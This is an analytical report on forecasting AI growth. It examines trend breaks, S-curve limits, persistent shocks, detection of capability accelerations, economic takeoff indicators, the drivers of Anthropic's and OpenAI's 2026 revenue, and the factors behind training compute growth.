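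It is still unclear whether growth has slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI saw some evidence of it in October, but the change was not statistically significant and might have been a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by July. A week later, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that Broadcom's shipments of the chips it makes for Google doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a more powerful chip model. Because a new generation arrives only once, the doubling is better read as a jump in level than as a growth rate that would continue at 16-fold a year.

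The unit of measurement can also affect whether growth appears to have changed. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined chip sales with measured performance on agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with many steps. Capacity for that work grew 4.6 times in a year, while plain computing power grew 2.6 times. Both figures are correct for the same chips, but an analyst who compared last year's growth in one unit with this year's in the other would wrongly find a break in the trend.

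### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling of an S-curve

A segmented fit assumes that growth continues at some constant rate after the last break. If growth follows an S-curve, it will eventually level off, and planners would like to know where. The standard S-curve is the logistic:

y = K / (1 + (K/y₀ − 1) × e^(−rt))

where *K* is the ceiling, y₀ is the starting value and *r* is the early growth rate. While *y* is much smaller than *K*, the formula comes very close to y₀ × e^(rt), which is plain exponential growth. The ceiling has dropped out, so early data say almost nothing about it.

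The two invented curves in this table both start at 1 and at first triple every year. One has a ceiling of 100 and the other of 1,000.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 21 | 26 |
| 4 | 45 | 75 |
| 5 | 71 | 196 |
| 6 | 88 | 422 |

After two years, or nine quarterly readings, the curves are only 7% apart. Anthropic's quarterly revenue scatters by about 15% around its own trend line, so noise of that size would hide the difference. A slightly higher early growth rate for the lower curve would bring the two even closer. They separate clearly only in the fourth year, when the lower curve is nearly halfway to its ceiling and has little rapid growth left.

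Fitting an S-curve anyway can give a precise but worthless answer. A logistic curve has three unknowns, so the last three quarters of Anthropic's revenue determine one exactly. That curve levels off at $19.5 billion a quarter, or $78 billion a year, but the company's run rate passed $78 billion in October, within a month of the last quarter used in the fit.

The opposite mistake is to ignore the ceiling because the fitted model doesn't include one. In Epoch AI's breakpoint fits, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about once a month. Twelve such doublings would multiply it by 4,096 in a year. The fit may well describe the past few months, but the rate can't last long, and nothing in the data shows when it will end. Information about a ceiling has to come from outside the series, such as the number of possible customers or the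 available supply of electricity.

AI benchmarks raise the same problem. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) modelled each AI system's score on a test as an S-curve that rises from 0% to 100% as the system's ability increases. They thought their difficulty estimates were probably too high for the newest tests, on which nearly all systems still scored close to zero. Those scores lay on the flat part of the curve, which makes it hard to estimate where the steep part begins.

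### Shocks that persist

Every forecast from a trend also depends on whether a surprise lasts. Suppose a company's revenue is 20% above trend in one quarter. It may return to the old trend, as it would after a single large order, or it may remain 20% above that trend in every later quarter because the company has won customers who stay.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compared these two assumptions for the costs of technologies. In the first, known as the trend-stationary model, the logarithm of cost equals a fixed line plus that year's noise, and the noise of one year has no effect on the next. The second is a random walk with drift:

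this year's value = last year's value + average growth + this year's shock

In a random walk, each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so shocks add up. Most of the series had only 15 or 20 points, too few for the standard test of whether shocks persist, so Farmer and Lafond pooled 53 technologies. For each past date, they forecast later costs from the five preceding yearly changes and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This produced more than 8,000 forecasts, some of which spanned real trend breaks. On average, the random walk gave more accurate forecasts, especially over short horizons.

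They also derived how large the errors should be. If the analyst estimates average growth from *m* past changes and forecasts τ periods ahead, then

expected squared error / K² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where the error is in logarithms and *K* is now the estimated size of a typical shock. The term τ comes from the future shocks, which would accumulate even if the analyst knew the true growth rate perfectly. The term τ²/m comes from misjudging that rate, and it grows faster because a wrong slope takes the forecast further off course with every period. The fraction in front allows for having to estimate *K* as well, and matters only when *m* is small.

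Anthropic's accounts give six quarterly changes, with a typical shock of 0.22 in logarithms, or about 25%. For a forecast one year ahead, *m* is 6 and τ is 4, so the right-hand side is (5/3) × (4 + 16/6), or 11.1. The typical error is the square root of 11.1, or 3.3, times 0.22, which is 0.74. This means the forecast will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.1.

The random walk's 95% range for Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2027 is wider still, from $49 billion to $930 billion. The trend-stationary model fitted to the same seven quarters gives $120 billion to $450 billion. Both ranges centre on more than $200 billion because both models continue Anthropic's roughly thirteenfold growth for another year, which few people would expect. The difference in width matters more here. With the same data, the top of the range is about 19 times the bottom if shocks last, but only about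 4 times if they fade.

For AI revenue, it seems safer to assume that shocks last, since customers who build a model into their work rarely leave all at once. Even then, the formula may give too narrow a range. Farmer and Lafond found that good years for a technology tended to follow other good years. If half of each quarter's surprise carried over into the next quarter's growth, Anthropic's range would be about a quarter wider on a log scale. They also found that technologies with faster progress had larger shocks, so a fast-growing series needs a wider range than a slow one. All of this evidence comes from the yearly costs of technologies such as chemicals, transistors and solar panels, and nobody has tested the formula on AI companies' quarterly sales.

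Data on production did little to improve forecasts of technology costs in one study. Wright's law predicts a technology's cost from how much of it people have made so far, while the generalised form of Moore's law uses only the passage of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two on past data, again with five changes per forecast. In the vast majority of cases, both forecasts missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

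Persistent shocks also make the segmented fit less reliable. Two or three good quarters in a row lift a random walk to a new level and leave it there, and on a logarithmic chart this looks just like a steeper line. The BIC formula above treats the distances from the line as independent, so it will too often indicate a break in a series that has only had a few good quarters by chance.

### How soon an acceleration shows

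Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, tested how quickly analysts could detect a real acceleration in AI capability. They began with a statistical model that puts AI models and benchmarks on one scale. An AI model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and its score rises along an S-curve as its capability increases. They fitted the statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks to get one capability number for each AI model.

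The detection test used simulated data with known capabilities. Capability rose in a straight line until a chosen date and then rose faster, while new benchmarks became harder at a steady pace. The test estimated capabilities from noisy simulated scores alone, then fitted two joined lines to the estimates for frontier models. It counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope exceeded the first by a set ratio. In the main example, the pace of capability growth doubled, and the method detected the change about three months after it began.

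Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, which surprised the researchers. They detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a twofold or an eightfold one.

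This speed comes with many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran the method on data with no acceleration, it signalled one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Suppose a planner puts the chance that an acceleration is under way at 20%, and the method catches every real one. An alarm then raises that chance only to about 40%. That justifies looking for other evidence, as Ho and colleagues recommend, but not a costly response.

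On real data they found a break in April 2024, after which capability rose 1.95 times as fast as before. This just missed their threshold of 2, so by their own rule they had not detected an acceleration. But other researchers had found a similar change in 2024 in the length of tasks that AI models can complete, with the doubling time falling from about seven months to four. The agreement between these two measures is better evidence of a change than either measure crossing a round-number threshold would be.

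Three months is also a best case that doesn't apply to revenue. Many companies release models throughout the year, and each new model can add a dozen or more scores. Over the same three months, a revenue analyst would get only one new figure for recognised revenue per company.

### Testing the whole economy

If AI transformed the economy, the change should eventually appear in national statistics. The economist William Nordhaus asked in 2021 whether the world was approaching an economic singularity, a point after which rapid progress in computing and AI makes growth keep speeding up. He proposed six tests:

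- whether capital can easily replace labour
- whether productivity growth is rising
- whether capital's share of income is rising
- whether capital is rising relative to output
- whether information technology is a rising share of capital
- whether more productivity growth is escaping the standard accounts

He concluded that the singularity was not near.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates this work every month in its Takeoff Tracker. The tracker keeps the tests on productivity growth, capital's share and information capital. It drops two others because they are hard to measure. It also drops the ratio of capital to output, because automation might raise or lower it. It adds indicators such as interest rates, output growth and energy use, for a total of 12.

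For each indicator, the lab fits a straight trend to data up to 2019, in most cases starting in 1997. It allows deviations from the trend to be autocorrelated, meaning that a value above trend tends to follow another value above trend. This partly addresses the problem of persistent shocks. The lab then runs a two-stage bootstrap. It simulates a history from the fitted model, refits the model to that history, and uses the refitted model to simulate the years after 2019. Repeating this many times gives a range of outcomes that reflects both ordinary noise and errors in estimating the trend.

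Finally, the lab compares the average of the past year's actual data with one-year averages from the simulations. A result at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of takeoff, one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild, one at or below the 20th as contradictory, and anything else as neutral. Averaging over a year removes much of the noise but slows the response, since a sudden change takes four quarters to show up in full.

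The latest reading has two indicators with strong evidence, three with mild and seven neutral.

| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; real interest rates; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

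If nothing had changed and the 12 indicators were independent, five or more would reach at least the mild level about 7% of the time, so five positive results would be suggestive but not rare. But the indicators overlap, which makes clusters of positive results more likely.

The two strong results are also weaker evidence of a recent change than the label suggests. The lab's simulations hold each trend flat from 2010, so a long-running rise counts as evidence if it continues. Capital's share of income and the share of software and R&D were both rising well before ChatGPT and have continued to rise. Output and productivity, the direct measures of growth, show no break. The lab sees no decisive evidence of takeoff.

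### What eight to twelve quarters can settle

Most AI revenue and compute series have eight to twelve usable quarters. With so few, the smallest change in growth an analyst could detect depends on how many quarters came after the change and on whether shocks fade or persist. The table gives the smallest ratio between the new and old yearly growth factors that would be significant at the 95% level. A ratio of 2 could mean that growth rose from 2.5 times a year to 5, or fell from 5 to 2.5. The calculation assumes noise as large as in Anthropic's accounts. It also assumes that the analyst already knows the date of the change, which makes detection easier.

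| Quarters since the change | 8 points, shocks fade | 12 points, shocks fade | 8 points, shocks persist | 12 points, shocks persist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 11.5 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 3.5 |

OpenAI's revenue growth slowed at the end of 2023 from 13.8 times a year to 3.2, a ratio of 4.3. With 12 data points and three quarters of later data, an analyst could have confirmed that slowdown even if shocks persist. Growth in new computing capacity slowed from 6 times a year to 2.5, a ratio of 2.4. A test could confirm a change of that size after two quarters if shocks fade, but not after four if they persist, at least with noise this large. That break is fairly secure too, because chip sales are probably steadier than one young company's revenue and we now have more than two years of later data.

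The changes of 2026 are much harder to confirm than OpenAI's break in 2023. Neither the surge early in the year nor the slowdown since August has passed a test that would have detected that break. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined growth rose from 4.7 times in 2025 to an annual pace of 7.5 times in the first part of 2026, a ratio of 1.6. Even with 12 data points over a full year, a change of that size would be borderline if shocks fade and far below the threshold if they persist. Growth has fallen since August to between two and three times a year, a larger change with a ratio of 2.5 to 3.8, but there is only about one quarter of data on it.

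Monthly run rates provide more points but help less than one would expect, because a slope is much easier to measure over a longer period. Twelve monthly figures cover one year, compared with three years for twelve quarterly figures. If the change comes in the middle of the series, the noise is the same and shocks fade, twelve quarterly points can detect a ratio of 1.6, while twelve monthly points can detect only a ratio of 4 or more.

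With so few data points, a test that finds no significant change is weak evidence that growth is steady, and it may lead a planner to assume that the old rate still holds. The full range of growth rates consistent with the data is more informative. If the data are consistent with growth by a factor of anywhere from 2 to 8 a year, a planner can prepare for both ends of that range.

Waiting for a statistically significant result is also slow. Suppose growth rises from 2.5 times a year to 4.6 times. With 12 data points and shocks that fade, an analyst needs three quarters of data after the rise, plus about five weeks for the accounts to be published, or about ten months in total. By then the quantity has grown about 3.6-fold.

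## Whether a revenue surge comes from adoption or from better models

A statistical test that needs ten months of data comes too late for most planners. They can also look at what is driving the growth, because some causes run out and others can return. You and Bye distinguish diffusion, the spread of an existing technology to more users and uses, from progress in the models. Diffusion slows a lot after a few years, but continued progress can keep opening new markets.

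### Where revenue growth comes from

A company's revenue growth is the product of three changes:

revenue growth factor = growth in customers × growth in use per customer × change in price

If the number of customers doubles, each uses three times as much and prices halve, revenue triples. Revenue can also grow when a company takes customers or usage from a rival, or when a better model can do work that no earlier model could. Both affect revenue by changing the number of customers, usage per customer or price.

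| Source of growth | What limits it | Can it recur? |
|---|---|---|
| More customers | The number of people and firms with a use for the product | Only until the market is full |
| More use per customer | Budgets, and the value of the work | Yes, if models can take on more of the work |
| Higher prices | Rivals' prices and free models | Rarely |
| Share taken from rivals | The whole market | Not for the industry, where gains and losses cancel out |
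| New uses opened by better models | The pace of progress and the size of each new market | Yes, while progress continues |

Falling prices have mostly slowed revenue growth. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites Morningstar data in which the price of AI text processing fell 97%, from $17 to 50 cents, between the end of 2024 and October 2026. Over roughly the same period, the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose about 20-fold. If their own prices had fallen as far, their models' output would have had to rise nearly 700-fold. The true increase is probably smaller, because the price data cover the whole market and these two companies sell mostly at the expensive end.

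A price cut raises revenue only if usage grows enough to more than offset it. Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September, so usage must rise 25% just to keep revenue level. Anthropic defended such cuts in its prospectus by pointing to a model it launched at a lower price in November 2025, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). Anthropic's revenue growth rose from 48% to 132% in the next quarter. But the model was apparently Opus 4.5, which came out just as coding agents became good enough to sell widely. Customers got a lower price and a better product at the same time, so the example is weak evidence for the effect of price alone.

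### Old customers and new ones

Net revenue retention is what a group of customers spends now as a percentage of what the same group spent a year earlier, including customers who have since left. Anthropic's was about 900% in September 2026. According to The Indian Express, this means customers who had spent $100 a year earlier were spending roughly $900.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12.3 times that of a year earlier. If the retention figure covers all its customers, then for every $100 of revenue a year ago, the same customers now bring in $900 and new ones about $330. Customers who were already paying a year ago therefore account for roughly 70% of the growth.

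Some of that 70% may come from adoption rather than better models, because adoption also happens inside a company. A bank that gives Claude to nine times as many programmers has the same retention figure as a bank whose programmers each give it nine times as much work, but the first bank's growth will end once all its programmers have Claude.

The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose about 12.5-fold, from about 950 to 11,900. This count can grow because existing customers spend more, as well as through new adoption. If every customer's spending rose ninefold, anyone who had been spending more than about $11,000 would now be included. Growth in the count and growth in spending per customer therefore partly measure the same thing, and adding them together would count much of the growth twice.

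Anthropic already has limited room to add customers among the largest companies. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that more than half of the Fortune 500 and more than 30% of the Global 2000 spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic. The number of customers spending that much can therefore grow to less than double in the Fortune 500 and at most a little over triple in the Global 2000. These customers can still spend far more, since $100,000 is less than the cost of one programmer at many of these companies.

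There is some evidence of new uses. Financial Express reports that in the third quarter, more than half of the customers spending more than $100,000 used both Anthropic's developer platform and at least one of its applications, up from around 30% in late 2025. These customers could be doing new kinds of work, or only using a second product for the same coding.

Growth has also spread beyond the biggest accounts. Customers outside the top five brought in 64% of revenue in the first quarter and 79% in the third, according to The Indian Express. Their spending rose from about $3 billion to $13.4 billion, while that of the top five rose from $1.7 billion to $3.6 billion. Combined with the top five's 25% share over nine months, these figures give a rough estimate that the top five increased their spending by about 17% between the second and third quarters, and everyone else by 57%. The first figure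 could be anywhere from 5% to 32% because the published percentages are rounded, but the largest customers clearly slowed more than the rest. One would expect this if the heaviest early users were nearing the top of their own S-curves.

### The case for a temporary surge

OpenAI's growth fell sharply after the first rush of ChatGPT users. You and Bye suggest that coding agents passed a threshold similar to ChatGPT's around the release of Opus 4.5. If so, programmers and their employers are adopting the new tools quickly, and growth will fade once most of those who want them have them.

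The timing roughly fits. OpenAI's growth rate dropped about thirteen months after ChatGPT's launch, and Anthropic's slowed about eight months after Opus 4.5. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* treats the slow third quarter as the biggest open question about Anthropic, and suggests that demand for its coding agent, Claude Code, may be close to saturation. The Irish Times says Anthropic and its rivals are still looking for a way into a market much bigger than coding.

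Early in 2026 some companies encouraged staff to use as much AI as possible, but they now watch the bills and set limits for their engineers, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Meta and Microsoft, both very large Anthropic customers, have been pushing staff towards tools built in-house. These changes would slow the rise in use per customer, which has been Anthropic's main source of growth.

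### The case for lasting growth

If each new level of capability starts its own adoption curve, total revenue can keep growing after any one market is saturated. You and Bye name two possible future thresholds: agents that can carry out large projects, and agents that can do most white-collar work outside coding.

Whether stacked S-curves add up to steady exponential growth depends on how often new waves arrive and how large they are. If each wave multiplies revenue by *c* and a new one starts every *T* years, then

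average yearly growth factor = *c* to the power 1/*T*

If each wave multiplies revenue by 4 and waves come every eighteen months, revenue grows about 2.5 times a year. ChatGPT and good coding agents arrived three years apart. If major thresholds like these come only every three years, each wave must multiply revenue by 27 to keep revenue tripling every year. The next wave would then have to raise the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic from about $130 billion to $3.5 trillion, compared with about $390 billion if a new threshold came every year. If each wave merely adds as many dollars as the last, revenue rises in a straight line and its growth rate falls every year.

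A rough estimate of OpenAI's revenue ceiling shows how the effects of adoption and better models differ. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*, written in late 2025, assumes that tasks people can do remotely account for 20% of a $110 trillion world economy. If current and near-term products make that work 10% more productive, and OpenAI captures 10% of the gain, its potential revenue is about $220 billion a year. Wider adoption moves revenue towards that ceiling, while a model that raises productivity by 20% instead of 10% doubles the ceiling to $440 billion, even without new customers.

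Epoch AI calls these inputs speculative, and sales have already cast doubt on them. The research newsletter Exponential View estimated that total generative AI sales had reached close to $200 billion a year by August 2026. The industry may then have been close to the limit of what such products could earn, but it seems more likely that the limit was higher than $220 billion, because models had improved a great deal in the meantime and many firms had barely begun to use them.

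Anthropic's sales depend heavily on new models. More than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. This doesn't mean that new models caused 80% of the growth, because existing customers tend to switch to the latest model for work they were already paying for. The share would be high even if each release added no new demand. But such a high share does mean that a developer that stopped releasing better models could quickly lose customers to one that continued.

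The strongest evidence for lasting growth is that the two companies' combined revenue growth sped up as they got larger, both in 2025 and in 2026 up to August. Growth would slow in a single market that was filling up.

### Why analysts add the two companies together

Anthropic started far behind OpenAI and overtook it, so some of its growth may have come from customers who would otherwise have paid OpenAI. Their spending raises Anthropic's growth rate but leaves the two companies' combined revenue unchanged, so measuring growth in combined revenue removes the effect of Anthropic catching up.

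Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $65 billion between January and the end of July, a factor of 7.2, while the combined run rate rose by a factor of 3.5. The remaining factor of about 2.1 came from Anthropic's share of the total rising from 30% to 62%. Its share was still 62% at the end of October, and it cannot double again because that would take it past 100%.

Adding the companies together also introduces a small distortion. When one part of a total grows faster than the other, it makes up more of the total each year and pulls the average growth rate up. If each company had repeated its 2025 growth rate in 2026, about ninefold for Anthropic and nearly fourfold for OpenAI, combined growth would still have risen from 4.7 times a year to about 5.4. This effect therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the apparent acceleration to 7.5.

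Anthropic accounts for all the rest. On these rounded figures, OpenAI's growth slowed to an annual pace of about 2.8 times over the same months, while Anthropic's rose to more than 20 times. The combined acceleration therefore reflects one company's success, largely with one kind of product, so it is weaker evidence of a general speed-up than it appears from the total.

The total also doesn't show whether growth came at the expense of other firms, such as Google. Anthropic counts the full price of cloud sales as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share, so a customer who switches from OpenAI to Anthropic through a cloud platform can raise the total without spending more.

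### What the 2026 figures can settle

If the surge was temporary, combined growth should have faded during 2026. It appears to have done so.

| Period | Combined run rate at start and end | Annualised growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1 |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.7 |
| January to March 2026 | $30 billion to $55 billion | 11 |
| April to July 2026 | $55 billion to $105 billion | 7 |
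| August to October 2026 | $105 billion to about $131 billion | 2 to 3 |

The drop from 11 to 7 is too uncertain to use, and You and Bye warn against taking it literally. If the run rate reached $55 billion in mid-April instead of at the end of March, the first factor falls to 8 and the second rises to 9, which turns the slowdown into a slight acceleration. A 10% error in the $55 billion figure would do the same.

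The growth rate from January to August is more certain. Even if the $30 billion was 10% too low and the $105 billion 10% too high, revenue still grew at a rate of more than five times a year, faster than in 2025. The autumn slowdown is also too large to be the result of a dating error of a week or two, although it depends on OpenAI's unofficial figures.

Anthropic's own run rate followed much the same pattern. It more than tripled in the first quarter and reached $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026). But it rose only from $65 billion at the end of July to $71 billion at the end of September, a pace that would multiply it by 1.7 in a year. Monthly revenue growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September, according to calculations by the former dotcom analyst Henry Blodget reported in the Irish Times. The run rate then rose 14% in October, to $81 billion. That was still the latest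 figure when the shares began trading on 19 November, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

Several explanations for the summer slowdown fit the temporary case, the lasting case or both, and they differ in what should come next.

| Explanation | What should follow | What happened in the autumn |
|---|---|---|
| The coding market is filling up | Growth stays low at both companies | OpenAI's run rate was flat from September to November, but Anthropic's rose |
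| Customers used less AI over the summer | Usage recovers everywhere | Anthropic recovered, while OpenAI did not |
| Anthropic's models fell behind | Anthropic recovers with a better model, partly at rivals' expense | Its recovery followed the release of Opus 5.5 |
| Prices fell | Usage grows faster than revenue | Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose tenfold from early August, while the company's run rate rose by about a quarter |

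The third explanation, which thezvi favours, fits best so far. It only weakly supports the case for lasting growth, because a better model that wins customers from a rival adds nothing to combined revenue. Combined revenue grew by about 8% in October, a pace that would multiply it by 2.6 in a year if it continued. The seasonal explanation is harder to rule out than the table suggests, since subscriptions brought in about three quarters of OpenAI's revenue in late 2025 and vary less over the year than usage. But the Irish Times notes that seasonal patterns normally appear in mature businesses, not in companies growing this fast.

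The 2026 data therefore show a real surge and a real slowdown, but not whether another surge will follow. A return to fourfold growth or more at both companies together, lasting two or three quarters, would favour the case for stacked S-curves, but strong growth at one company while the other shrinks would not.

### Other companies that grew this fast

Growth above 100% a year is very rare once a company has more than $1 billion in revenue. Exponential View, which You and Bye quote, observes that software companies usually slow down one or two years after finding a product that sells. Epoch AI, leaving out growth through mergers, found four American companies in the past half-century that had gone from less than $1 billion to more than $10 billion in revenue within three years: Google, Uber, the gas exporter Cheniere Energy and the vaccine maker Moderna. Google later reached $100 billion,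 but none of the others had passed $40 billion.

In 2025, OpenAI expected revenue of $13 billion for the year and projected that it would grow 2.3-fold in 2026, 2-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028, reaching about $100 billion in three years. Epoch AI found no company that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion that fast.

| Company | Years from about $10 billion to $100 billion |
|---|---|
| ByteDance | 5 |
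| Tesla, Meta | 7 |
| Nvidia, Apple, Amazon | 8 |
| Walmart | 9 |
| Google | 10 |

The search relied largely on asking AI chatbots and spot-checking the answers, so it may have missed some cases. It also compared calendar years, which can hide a sudden burst. Nvidia, for example, took eight years but made almost all of the climb in the last two.

Epoch AI found only three companies that had more than doubled their revenue in a single year from a starting point above $10 billion. Nvidia did it twice. Gilead Sciences grew from $11 billion to $25 billion in 2014 with a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere grew from $16 billion to $33 billion in 2022, when gas prices soared. Revenue at Gilead and Cheniere levelled off and then fell over the next two years.

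Whether growth lasted depended on its source. Gilead's drug cured its patients, which left fewer people to treat, and Cheniere benefited from high prices that later fell. Nvidia kept selling better chips to customers who wanted more of them. AI developers look more like Nvidia, but Nvidia's growth came from the same AI boom, so it is little independent evidence that such growth can last.

The historical comparison has also predicted AI revenue badly. If Anthropic's run rate stays at $81 billion until the end of December, it will book about $53 billion for 2026. It would then need to grow 1.9-fold to reach $100 billion in 2027, up from less than $5 billion in 2025. OpenAI's projection also looks less extreme. Its reported run rates imply around $35 billion of revenue in 2026, ahead of the $30 billion it projected, so it would need to grow 1.7-fold a year to reach $100 billion in 2028. The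 historical comparison is still a good reason to expect growth to slow at some point, but it doesn't reliably predict when.

### How quickly usage can fall

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use, so they can spend less without cancelling anything. Some large ones have agreed to minimum spending over a year or more, but many have no long-term contract and can cut back or leave at any time (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*).

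If usage fell by a quarter, Anthropic's run rate would drop by about 20%, or $16 billion, within four weeks. A software company with annual contracts would lose the same business only as contracts came up for renewal. A reversal at Anthropic would therefore be sharper but easier for outsiders to notice, provided the company kept publishing its run rate. Its costs would not fall as quickly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts Anthropic's fixed compute commitments with its customers' freedom to leave.

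High retention gives little assurance against a sudden fall in revenue, because it compares customers' spending with a year earlier. If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing after September, its fourth-quarter revenue would still be more than eight times that of a year earlier. Retention could stay at several hundred percent for two more quarters even though customers had stopped increasing their spending.

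The prospectus warns that growth could slow "more rapidly than we anticipate", according to Hindustan Times. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that a later version is firmer, stating that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and thezvi dismisses most of the text in these filings as boilerplate. The warnings are a reason not to extend the 2026 trend line, but they don't specify when growth will slow or by how much.

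### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasters who expected growth to fade have also made large mistakes. According to Epoch AI, investor reports suggested that Anthropic projected at most fourfold growth in 2026, which would have taken its run rate to no more than $36 billion by December. It passed that level by May. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that around the start of June, the company told investors its run rate would exceed $50 billion by the end of July. It reached about $65 billion. That same month, PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140%, with an upper bound of 170%. The published retention figure was more than five times that upper bound.

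Adjusting for a recent slowdown sometimes made a forecast worse. Epoch AI extended Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue trends and expected Anthropic to overtake OpenAI in August 2026. Its statistical test moderately favored a slower trend for Anthropic, and using that trend moved the date to December. Anthropic was ahead by the end of March.

Anthropic's managers had better data than any outsider and still underestimated demand. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in May that the company had planned its capacity for tenfold growth a year, but that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter, according to the French technology site Clubic. Eighty-fold annual growth means roughly tripling in a quarter, whereas tenfold growth means a rise of 78%. After three months, the company was therefore serving about 1.7 times the demand it had planned for.

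The 80-fold pace didn't last, and the tenfold plan may turn out close to right for the year. Tenfold growth from $9 billion would bring the run rate to $90 billion at the end of December. Compared with a path of steady growth toward that figure, Anthropic was almost 90% ahead at the end of July but only about 30% ahead at the end of October. From there it needs to grow 5.4% a month to reach the target. thezvi quotes someone who had bet against tenfold growth in 2026 and thought he had lost, but who gave himself about a 30% chance of winning after the weak third quarter.

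## Which parts of compute growth can continue

Compute has firmer limits than revenue because it depends on chips, buildings and electricity, which take time to produce. Analysts can also measure the factors behind its growth separately, and some of those factors have an upper limit.

### The factors of a training run

The compute used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip, the share of that peak achieved, and the training time. Its yearly growth factor is therefore the product of the yearly growth factors of those four quantities. Epoch AI estimated each of the four growth factors from the largest models released since 2018.

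| Factor | Growth per year | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 (1.50 to 1.91) | None of its own; depends on supply and budgets |
| Speed per chip | 1.41 (1.36 to 1.48) | Physics, at some distance |
| Length of the run | 1.53 (1.37 to 1.71) | About nine months |
| Share of peak speed achieved | About 1.1 (1.0 to 1.2) | 100%, and less in practice |

Together, the first three factors multiply training compute by 3.6 a year, and the last would raise that to 4.0. Measured directly, training compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year. The figures differ slightly because different details are known about each model. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest.

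The share of peak speed has the most obvious ceiling but matters least. A developer that now achieves 40% could increase its share by at most 2.5 times, which would take almost ten years if the share grew 1.1 times a year. Very large runs may lower the share, because chips that work together must constantly exchange data. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that with present technology, a three-month run becomes inefficient above 2 × 10^28 operations. The largest run with a public estimate, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26. If the largest runs grew 5 times a year from there, they would reach the limit in a little over two years. The limit would be higher for longer runs, since they need fewer chips at once for the same total.

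Chip speed has no such fixed limit, but part of its past growth came from using less precise numbers, which take less memory and time to process. Precision can fall only so far before models get worse. In *AI and Compute*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) compared Nvidia's main AI chips of 2017 and 2020. At full precision, the newer chip did only 5% more operations per dollar. It trained models two to three times faster mainly because it could work with less precise numbers.

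### Why runs stop getting longer

Suppose a developer wants the best model it can have on a fixed release date. An earlier start gives more training time but commits the developer to older chips and older methods. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, and that chips provide 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. Each year of delay therefore makes a month of training 3 × 1.35, or 4.05, times as productive. For a run of *L* years,

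useful output is proportional to *L* × 4.05^(−*L*)

This is largest when *L* = 1 / ln(4.05), which is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months, which is wide mostly because the pace of improvement in methods is uncertain. Faster research makes long runs less attractive. If methods improved by a factor of 6 each year, the best length would fall to under six months.

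The limit is soft. By the same formula, a twelve-month run produces only 6% less than the best possible run, and an eighteen-month run 30% less. Developers can also add new chips partway through a run, which weakens the case for waiting for better ones. But even with chip progress removed from the calculation, the best length would rise only to eleven months.

Since 2020, training runs for the largest language models have become about 1.4 times longer each year. At that pace, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Training compute for these models has grown about 5 times a year. If runs stopped getting longer, it would grow about 3.6 times a year (5 / 1.4), doubling every 6.5 months instead of every 5.2. After three years, it would have grown 46-fold instead of 125-fold.

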